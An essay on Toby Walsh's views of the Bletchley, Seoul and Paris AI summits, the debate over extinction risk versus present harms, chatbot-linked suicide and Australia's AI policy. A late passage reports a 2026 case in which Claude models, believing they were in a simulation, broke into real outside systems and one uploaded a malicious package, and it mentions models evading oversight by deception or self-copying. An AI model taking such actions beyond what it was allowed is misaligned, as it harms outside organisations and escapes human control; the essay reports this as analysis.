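# Toby Walsh on the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

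## The three summits and Toby Walsh

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments met at three international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. The meetings produced several declarations, a plan for testing new AI models and a set of promises by AI companies, none of them legally binding. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts the New Delhi summit of February 2026 as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. Australia signed at each of the first three, and Toby Walsh is one of the Australians who have commented publicly on the results.

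Walsh is Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) and Chief Scientist of the university's AI Institute. His work ranges from automated reasoning, which gets computers to draw logical conclusions, to the effects of AI on society. The National Press Club of Australia, which booked him for an address on 25 February 2026 titled "AI, boom or doom", billed him in *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh* as one of the world's leading researchers in the field. He is a Fellow of the Australian Academy of Science and has held research posts in six European countries. He has advised governments, companies and international bodies on AI, and he writes books for general readers, including *Machines Behaving Badly*.

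Walsh seems to have followed the Bletchley Park summit without attending it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists confirmed participants by organisation, not by individual, but neither UNSW nor any other Australian university is included.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as AI improves. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, for instance through bias, deception or harm to mental health. Walsh took part in a dispute over how much attention the summits should give to existential risk and how much to present harms.

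### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and leaders of civil society groups attended. Australia sent its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and its minister for industry and science, Ed Husic.

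On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included both the United States and China, which was a large part of the news. New Zealand was on the list of expected governments but was not an original signatory. It joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The declaration does not use the word "existential". Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025) lists existential risks among its subjects,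 but that is an interpretation of "catastrophic". The declaration also addresses present harms in an earlier paragraph on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, all of which the signatories called "critically important".

The 28 countries agreed on an agenda with two items. The first was to identify the AI risks that worried them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second was for each country to develop its own policies in response, including tests for models, more openness from companies and more expertise inside government. Countries would collaborate on this second item "as appropriate", and their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The text states an intention to meet again in 2024, but it sets no deadlines and creates no body to monitor compliance.

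The countries present also backed a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, represented Australia on the panel overseeing the report, according to the Australian government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and the EU backed a separate statement on safety testing, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. China did not take part. Under the plan, outside evaluators would test frontier models before and after release for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society at large. Governments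 would ensure that models developed in their own countries were tested, and would share results with other countries where they could do so safely. The UK's own contribution was to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

Descriptions of this second document vary in strength, which matters for judging whether the signatories kept their word. According to the chair's summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before their release. The statement itself, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much softer. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in the capacity to do them. A company could have released a model with no outside test without breaking any rule, though this would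 have gone against the spirit of the statement.

The chair's summary records that several participants at Bletchley thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Some suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it. The summit left these ideas for later meetings. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Marles as saying, "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability." Walsh gave his own assessment within days.

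### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the follow-up on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than the first summit, and the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that most of the meetings took place online. The hosts also widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair spread of AI's benefits.

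The Seoul summit produced four documents, and news reports often confuse them with one another. Three are agreements between governments, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

National leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The signatories were the EU and the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Most of the declaration is general. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and said national rules should be compatible with one another. The most relevant part for Australia is the fourth paragraph, where they supported efforts "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". The last phrase is broad enough that a country could sign in good faith with no institute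 and no firm plan to found one.

The Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration and issued by the same eleven parties, is a more technical document about cooperation in the science of AI safety. The signatories wanted their testing methods to be compatible, and they listed steps they "may" take: sharing information about what models can do, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations and datasets together. They also stated a "shared ambition" to form an international network. The Australian government (2024) announced that Australia would join that network and that the industry department would coordinate its involvement. Australia set up a dedicated institute only later.

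On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Its signatories included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed the Bletchley Declaration, but not Brazil, Ireland or China, which had. Neuillé wrote that China was absent from the summit, but according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese representatives attended in person and joined that day's safety discussions.

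The ministerial statement has the most specific content of the three. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would count as "severe" unless mitigated. Their examples were models that might meaningfully help a non-state group develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The ministers stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

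The fourth document came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, among them Zhipu.ai of China; others came from the US, Europe and the Middle East. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments work like this:

- Each company publishes a safety framework that explains how it will measure the risks of its frontier models.
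- In that framework it sets the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and explains how it will stay below them.
- If it can't keep the risk below a threshold, it doesn't develop or deploy the model.
- It publishes the thresholds before the summit in France.

On paper, the companies' commitments go further than anything the governments promised, because they include a condition under which a company must stop. But each company sets its own threshold, and the commitments are voluntary. Freshfields acknowledged that some observers had criticised this, but replied that voluntary commitments have long been a normal tool for governing new technology. The firm thought the real novelty was that Chinese and American companies had accepted the same terms. That seems right, but it doesn't address what happens to a company that breaks its promise, and the commitments include no penalty.

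### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. In a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so stops people from "being on the front foot". She said the word "action" was meant to show people, after Bletchley and Seoul, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, global governance, and trust in AI, which covered the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul.

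The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in English. Its priorities include wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, good outcomes for workers, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". Nine founding countries also launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

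The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. In it the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention frontier AI or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for by then.

The statement's official list of signatories has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has the same list in French. Reports of "60 countries", such as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, appear to have counted the two international bodies as countries. China and Australia both signed, and Australia had also sat on the summit's steering committee, according to the Australian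 government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Like the earlier declarations, the statement was a non-binding pledge.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration. The US never formally set out its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best guide is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he told the other leaders that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he mentioned only as the title of an earlier conference. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports his objections. Vance believed that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and he complained that EU rules on online content and privacy burden small companies with unacceptable costs. He said American AI would stay free of "ideological bias"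 and not become a tool for censorship. None of these objections addresses a particular clause in the declaration, and it's hard to find one that would have obliged the US to regulate anything.

The British explanation was shorter. Washington had complained about too much regulation, but the UK appeared to find the statement too thin. A government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance", and thought it failed to deal with "harder questions around national security". Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated those reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had similarly urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.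 The French version has a footnote that limits the declaration to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, which may be part of what the British had in mind on security.

Not everybody believed the UK's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI businesses cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the US. But its spokesman also said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and Vance had just made opportunity his theme. The UK has kept to its national security explanation, and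 the public statements can't show whether a wish to stay close to Washington also played a part.

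## What Walsh thought the summits achieved

Walsh assessed the Bletchley Park summit on 6 November 2023, four days after it ended. His comment, one of nine from Australian experts in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2023), is three paragraphs long, and the last is about Australia.

Walsh predicted that the Bletchley Declaration "will have modest impact". He said it had helped to build "some international consensus around AI risks" but had achieved little else. He expected much more from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October, two days before the summit. He thought Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and the summit's host, could be somewhat annoyed that Biden had upstaged him. Sunak, he said, had "a talking shop that not all international leaders attend", while Biden "gets down to business with some concrete initiatives".

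An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government, and it doesn't need a vote in Congress. This one also required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results and other critical information with the US government, as Professional Security reported on the day. Civil rights was among its other subjects, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. The law firm Linklaters, in *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*, called the order a significant step for a country that had so far regulated AI more slowly than China or the EU. The testing plan from Bletchley was loosely worded by comparison, which is probably why Walsh preferred the order.

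Walsh cautioned that an executive order affects how government operates more than how business does, and that it "can always be overturned by an incoming President". The first point seems slightly too strong, given what the order demanded of developers. The second proved important when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Walsh also declared that he receives funding from the Australian Research Council and from google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The disclosure is relevant because Google DeepMind was one of the companies that backed the testing plan at Bletchley. But his statement shows little sign of favouring Google, since it praises an order requiring big developers to hand over their test results.

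Many people shared his view that week. One academic quoted by the University of Oxford said, "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress," and thought the American order was much more successful. Rebecca Johnson, a PhD researcher at the University of Sydney, gave the order four stars out of five and the declaration two, but mainly because she thought the British had picked the wrong risks. Walsh was still among the more pessimistic of the nine experts in Scimex. Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast called the signing "a critical and watershed moment", though he asked how anyone would enforce the declaration.

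Walsh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the outcomes of the Seoul or Paris summits. When Kim (2025) asked him about regulation in *AI Expert Professor Toby Walsh*, six weeks after the Paris summit, he didn't mention any summit in his answer.

### The case that Bletchley did more

In his statement, Walsh judged the declaration from the summit's first day but left out the safety-testing statement and the scientific report, which Sunak announced on the second. Johanna Weaver, director of the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University, focused mainly on those two in her comments for the same collection.

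Her view of the declaration was close to Walsh's. She called it "an important international milestone" but "lacking in urgency", since it named no specific safeguards and set no timeline. The testing statement impressed her more, though she said it lacked specifics on implementation. As she read it, it committed governments to independent tests of frontier models before and after release, and it signalled "an end to tech companies marking their own homework". This reading is generous, because the statement wasn't binding.

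Weaver's other choice was the report on the science of frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio. She compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The hope was that politicians who disagreed about policy could at least argue from the same independent evidence.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made the fullest defence, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that both agreements were "relatively thin on detail" and that Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit". He also conceded that the word "summit" may have been a mistake, because it makes people expect leaders haggling until 4am over a binding text.

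His argument depends on the alternative to Bletchley being no meeting at all, since nobody was offering to host a better summit. Governments and companies held no such conversation when the internet was young, and Martin thought people now live with daily cyber attacks as a result. He also defended inviting China, arguing that no set of rules could be truly global without its signature and that excluding it would do nothing to slow its AI development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, was similarly pleased to see Kenya, the US and China in the same declaration. But in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) said its success would depend on whether they cooperated on the concrete steps that had to follow.

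Martin also answered the charge that Biden upstaged Sunak. He suggested that people in a more optimistic country might have described Biden's order as a success for the summit, because a smaller power's initiative had acted as a "forcing function" on a superpower. If he is right, Walsh was partly comparing the summit with one of its own effects. The reply would be strong if there were evidence for it, but Martin offers none from Washington, and the timing fits just as well with a White House that wanted to speak first.

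The two men differed mostly because Martin compared Bletchley with having no summit, while Walsh compared it with the firmest national action of the same week. Both could be right. *On the UK Summit* more or less combines their views, criticizing how much talk there was relative to action but calling the summit "a net highly positive event versus not having it".

Walsh and Martin do differ on one point of fact, which is how much the participants agreed about risks. Although Walsh was critical of the summit, he credited it with some consensus. Martin, who defended the summit and was present at the discussions, reported a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the main risks were. His account suggests that the agreement behind the signatures was shallower than Walsh allowed.

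### What lasted

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Computer Weekly reported. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Walsh's second caveat came true in full, which weakens his main comparison. While the order stood, it gave the US government a right to developers' test results, which no summit text gave anyone. He may well have been right about 2024, then, but "much greater" looks doubtful as a forecast of lasting impact.

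The safety institutes have a better record than the order. The US and the UK both announced theirs at Bletchley. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced institutes, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson argued in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* that Bletchley had established the idea of such an institute and that Seoul's plan for a network made it an international effort. The UK kept its institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, took the UK's continued investment in it as a sign that the country might defend what it had started at Bletchley.

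It is harder to say how much of this was due to the summits. The Biden administration announced the American institute in the same week as the order, and it might have founded one anyway. The clearest link is in Australia. When its government announced an institute late in 2025, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton said the government was delivering on a commitment made at Seoul, according to remarks published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. His statement is some evidence that the summit mattered, but not proof, because ministers like to present new spending as a promise kept.

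Bengio's panel also delivered, publishing an interim report to open the Seoul summit, the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and two updates by the end of that November. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris, but "that didn't happen!" He treated this as something his audience had already seen. His *Paris AI Summit summary* noted that the Paris statement doesn't mention the report. Campos and Touzet likewise thought the French hosts had sidelined the hundred scientists behind it. Weaver's comparison with climate science therefore holds for how the report was written, but governments at Paris did not base their arguments on it.

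The consensus on risks, the only achievement Walsh granted, has lasted least well. Six months after Bletchley, 25 leading AI scientists warned in the journal *Science* that governments were not doing enough about the dangers they had acknowledged, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, and the US did not sign the Paris statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the Paris summit as a turn to "boosterism". The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies moved the same way, issuing a statement mainly about power grids and economic disruption. Lawfare noted that the statement had dropped deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats.

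Later meetings did little to repair this. In the week of the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on international governance and recommended smaller and regional meetings instead. That August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States and China had moved further apart at that summer's summits.

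Walsh's phrase "modest impact" was accurate for the declaration, which is what he was describing. It would understate the impact of the summit as a whole, because the institutes and the report lasted longer than both the consensus he credited and the executive order he preferred.

### Whether companies changed what they do

The strongest claim for the summits is that they changed how companies behave. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) said the Paris statement did almost nothing for safety, but credited Bletchley and Seoul with "specific commitments from large AI firms" on testing. The easiest of these commitments to check are the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul to have ready before the Paris summit, because Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* names all sixteen original signatories.

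The Paris summit would have been a natural place to check on the companies' commitments, but its programme included no follow-up with them, according to Campos and Touzet, and the deadline passed without a public review. The best later count is in the second update to Bengio's report. According to the summary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, their implementation "can be mixed", and outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify.

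This doesn't mean that twelve of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul met their commitment. Some of the twelve may not have signed there, since other companies joined later, and a framework published in, say, October 2025 would have missed the deadline by eight months. Publication also doesn't show that a company was acting on the Seoul commitments. By then the EU was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with its own procedures for managing risk, and a company might have written its framework with that code in mind.

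Martin suggested a mechanism that can be tested, at least roughly. He wrote that deadlines matter in bureaucracies, and that big technology companies are bureaucracies as much as governments are. If so, documents should pile up just before summits, and they did. Six leading AI companies released safety policies in the week before Bletchley. The interim version of the scientific report came out just in time for Seoul, and the full version just in time for Paris.

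However, policies written to meet a deadline can lack substance, and a company can publish one on time without changing how it builds models. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the six policies lacked key detail. In a review described by The Oxford Scientist, fifteen academics concluded that leading companies were not meeting the British government's best practices for frontier safety.

Better evidence would involve a cost. Suppose a company delayed a profitable model because it had crossed a threshold in its Seoul framework, or changed one because a government institute had found a fault before release. If the company's internal records gave the commitment as the reason, that would be hard to explain away. A comparison would help as well: if the companies that signed at Seoul tested more thoroughly than similar companies that didn't, and hadn't already done so before May 2024, the summit would deserve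 some of the credit. (Only some, because the more careful companies may also have been the readier to sign.)

The French hosts also accidentally set up a rough experiment when they stopped asking about the frameworks. If companies let theirs lapse after February 2025, pressure from the earlier summits had probably been keeping them in place. If companies kept them up, they may have formed a lasting habit or may have had their own reasons all along. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require records of what companies did when a test result threatened a launch date, and those records are mostly internal to the companies.

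## Distant dangers or present harms

The hosts of the Bletchley Park summit focused on frontier AI and the extreme harms it might cause, which angered one group of experts. Fifteen months later, the hosts in Paris angered a different group by focusing on innovation, jobs and wider access to AI.

The argument is older than the summits. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement, signed by some of the field's best-known researchers, calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Others objected. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar, two professors at the Université de Montréal, and their co-authors argued against making extinction the focus.

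### What the critics wanted discussed

Rebecca Johnson, the Sydney researcher, thought the British had picked the wrong risks. In her comment for the Science Media Centre, she described a field split between "the Now", AI's immediate effects, and "the Then", its possible future risks. She called the British approach "steeped in existential risk rhetoric" and blamed the influence of one faction, the AI safety community. Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford also thought the summit had neglected present harms.

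Johnson's description doesn't fit the declaration very well, because the declaration has a paragraph on fairness, bias and privacy. It fits the second day better, because the testing plan covered only frontier models. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, complained that the declaration's signatories mentioned the need for different cultural perspectives but didn't name the cultural biases already present in language and image models.

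Johanna Weaver said the focus on frontier models was "warranted" because their misuse could cause existential harm, provided it didn't come at the expense of safety and fairness in the less powerful systems already in use. Karin Verspoor, a dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, also supported the declaration but wanted a system for reporting harm from AI in everyday use, like those that exist for medicines.

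The complaint about Paris was the opposite of Johnson's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the omission of catastrophic risks from a leaked draft of the Paris statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The final text was identical to the draft. Transformer also reported that Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

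Whether "negligence" is fair depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Two months before the Paris summit, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Leaving the subject out of an international statement on AI is very hard to defend if that estimate is even roughly right, but reasonable if Bouverot was right.

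### Walsh on superintelligence

Walsh's comment on Bletchley doesn't take a side between distant dangers and present harms. He credited the summit with some consensus "around AI risks" without saying which risks, and he complained about too little action, not about the agenda.

He said much more in the week of the Paris summit. In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, Walsh (2025) explained why superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, didn't trouble him much. The headline also included the words "and I'm not worried", but the essay is more qualified. In the full text, published by the Australian Computer Society (ACS) as *Could AI outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, Walsh wrote that superintelligence "doesn't greatly concern me", but only "putting agency aside", meaning a system's ability to act in the world.

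His reasons for calm were fairly general. He thought that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, and that people already live with a form of superintelligence, because no one person knows how to build a nuclear power station but people collectively do. He argued that competition, such as that between Apple and Samsung, keeps this collective intelligence in check as long as governments set the rules.

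The claim about wisdom is the weakest part of the case. Plenty of brilliant people are reckless, and a machine could be very good at reaching a goal without ever doubting it. The comparison with companies is better, but companies consist of people, who can refuse an order or go to prison. Walsh also answered Hinton's point that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones by saying that babies control their parents. But babies can do so only because their parents care about them, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI system care about people that reliably. Walsh conceded that "in broad terms, Hinton has a point".

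His exception for agency may matter more than any of this. He found it "especially troubling" that companies like OpenAI were already selling AI agents, and he thought it would be very irresponsible to give AI control over critical infrastructure or the ability to make dangerous DNA. Shortly afterwards, he wrote that the Paris summit had "highlighted the growing divide" between those who want more regulation and those, like the US, who want to deploy AI faster. He worried about the incentives to win the race and "to ignore such risks".

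Just before this remark about a summit, Walsh described the risks of attacks on infrastructure and engineered diseases, so he shared some of Russell's concern. But he didn't mention the Paris statement or criticise the people who wrote it.

Walsh's later comments are about AI in general. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), he granted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a lot to gain from talking up his company's technology. But he added that leaders in other sciences don't issue warnings like Altman's, which suggests he didn't think hype fully explained them. The science writer Philip Ball is more suspicious. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself".

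### Did he change his mind?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance over the next ten years above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad routes to catastrophe that worry experts: people using powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it.

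In his essay, republished by the Australian Human Rights Institute at UNSW as *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh responded by ranking five extinction scenarios from least to most probable. The first and vaguest was that a superintelligence might kill people in some way they can't imagine. The second was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh objected that this "confuses intelligence with power", because paperclip factories need planning permission and opponents would take the project to court.

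Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises the more probable scenarios. The third is an engineered pandemic. Walsh cited a Stanford University experiment in which researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, but he pointed out that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. (This tendency among natural viruses may not limit someone designing one.) The fourth is nuclear war, which AI might trigger by getting into command systems or feeding false intelligence to the military. The fifth, which Walsh considers most probable, appears to be social disruption through misinformation, which would mean that it grows out of a present harm.

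Walsh still doubted the most dramatic scenarios, but his reasons had changed. In 2025 he argued from what intelligence is like in general. By 2026 he was checking the scenarios one at a time for practical obstacles, which made his argument more careful and also easier to prove wrong. He wrote that superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", then admitted that AI had just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics.

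His book *God AI* came out the same year. *Toby Walsh presents 'God AI'* (2026), a notice in The Weekly Times for a library talk in October, warns of "clear risks that powerful AI threatens our very existence". That is the organisers' wording and may be stronger than his. But in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from the book, Walsh (2026) discusses a related danger, that an advanced AI could do something disastrous if given a badly thought-out instruction. The name comes from the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In February 2025 Walsh had written that he hoped for a future with "godlike artificial intelligence" soon.

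Walsh's emphasis seems to have changed more than his views. He had warned about AI agents and engineered diseases in 2025, and in 2026 he still thought some popular scenarios were far-fetched. He had not turned against the technology either. In August 2026 he told a German interviewer that AI helps him survey research and work on proofs, and that scientists who don't use it won't be competitive, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Aufschwung oder Untergang?*.

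### Chatbots and suicide

Walsh has used his strongest language about harm that has already happened. At a forum in late 2025, transcribed in *AI — Future Directions* (Durrant-Whyte, Lu and colleagues, 2026), he worried about "really small harms, but multiplied by billions of people". He was thinking of social media and of people who now use chatbots as therapists or companions. He had recently heard an interview with the parents of someone who died by suicide after long sessions with ChatGPT.

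He made the case at length in his National Press Club address in February 2026. According to ACS, he said his anger at the industry had turned to outrage over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide. Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his death and that the company had rushed its GPT-4o model to market without adequate testing. "I hope they win," Walsh said. He also said OpenAI's own documents showed that it had deliberately removed long-standing safeguards in the months before Raine's death to keep users engaged.

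Walsh also cited figures that OpenAI had released the previous October, which showed that about 1.2 million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The figures don't measure how many of these people the chatbot made worse or how many it helped, and many would have been at risk anyway. But the product's design matters a great deal because even a small change in how the model responds would reach a very large number of vulnerable people.

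Walsh argued that chatbots are "designed to be sycophantic" because companies would earn less from a product that challenged its users or tried to keep conversations short. Some Australians had written to him about chatbots that confirmed their wild theories and told them they had "cracked the code".

The address also covered other present harms, though these remarks were not about the summits. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he cited internal Meta documents attributing 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, to scam advertisements and banned goods. He condemned AI companions, dangerous medical advice and deepfakes, and called training AI on copyrighted books theft. ORF's *KI* (2026), a radio programme about his views that July, had a title that translates as "AI: the greatest heist in human history".

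### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Much of the disagreement between Johnson, Weaver and Russell is about whether attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from the other. Johnson wrote as though Australia had to choose between them. Weaver thought governments could address both, though she warned that focusing on one could distract from the other.

If extreme risks had been crowding out present harms, then present harms should have gained attention when the French hosts of the Paris summit dropped extreme risks. They gained a little. The signatories wrote about workers, market concentration and the integrity of information, but they set no tests or deadlines for these either, and Transformer described the summit as a showcase for French technology companies. Enthusiasm for AI seems to have displaced concern about both extreme risks and present harms. Nataliya Ilyushina, a research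 fellow at RMIT University, had argued for a similar shift after Bletchley, when she told the Science Media Centre that a focus on cybersecurity was sidelining the risks of adopting AI too slowly.

The Raine case suggests that the two concerns can also share a remedy. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit and half a year after the company had backed the Bletchley plan for testing frontier models. A government institute that tests whether such a model helps with weapons could also test how it responds to a suicidal teenager. But the participants at Bletchley had national security and public safety in mind, and a model could pass every test for those risks and still be dangerous to someone like Raine. Johnson's objection is stronger when applied to the choice of tests than to the declaration's wording, because testers have limited time and somebody has to decide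 what they look for.

Events in 2026 made her line between "the Now" and "the Then" harder to draw. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN that August and The Indian Express in September.

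These were present harms, since they happened to real organisations, but they were also small examples of the loss of control that people at Bletchley had worried about. They support Walsh's warning about agency but weaken his argument about planning permission, because nobody needs a permit to upload software. They were far less serious than extinction, and they were possible only because of a human mistake.

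By then, extreme risks were back on the international agenda. Tribe (2026) reported in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* that the heads of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow development. Later in September, world leaders raised the race to superintelligence at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but wanted practical solutions. Some experts were far more alarmed than Walsh. Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

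Walsh's position is probably closest to Weaver's. He takes both kinds of risk seriously, and in the same year he campaigned about chatbots and published a book about superintelligence. But unlike Johnson, he has never said that the Bletchley summit focused on the wrong risks, and his one worried sentence about the race in Paris is much milder than Russell's charge of negligence.

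## Australia's signature and Australia's action

Walsh's statement on Bletchley was harshest about his own country. He wrote that Biden's order had moved the US to the front in dealing with AI's risks, but Australia "sadly remains at the back of the pack". He meant AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and he gave Scimex evidence on both.

The federal government had asked the public how it should support responsible AI, and more than 500 groups and individuals had sent submissions. Walsh called the number unprecedented and complained that the government still hadn't responded. He said other countries were investing billions of dollars in AI while Australia invested tens of millions. According to him, the government had announced some investment, then quietly shelved it without spending anything. He thought the government had funded quantum technology properly, but that AI was arguably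 ten times the opportunity.

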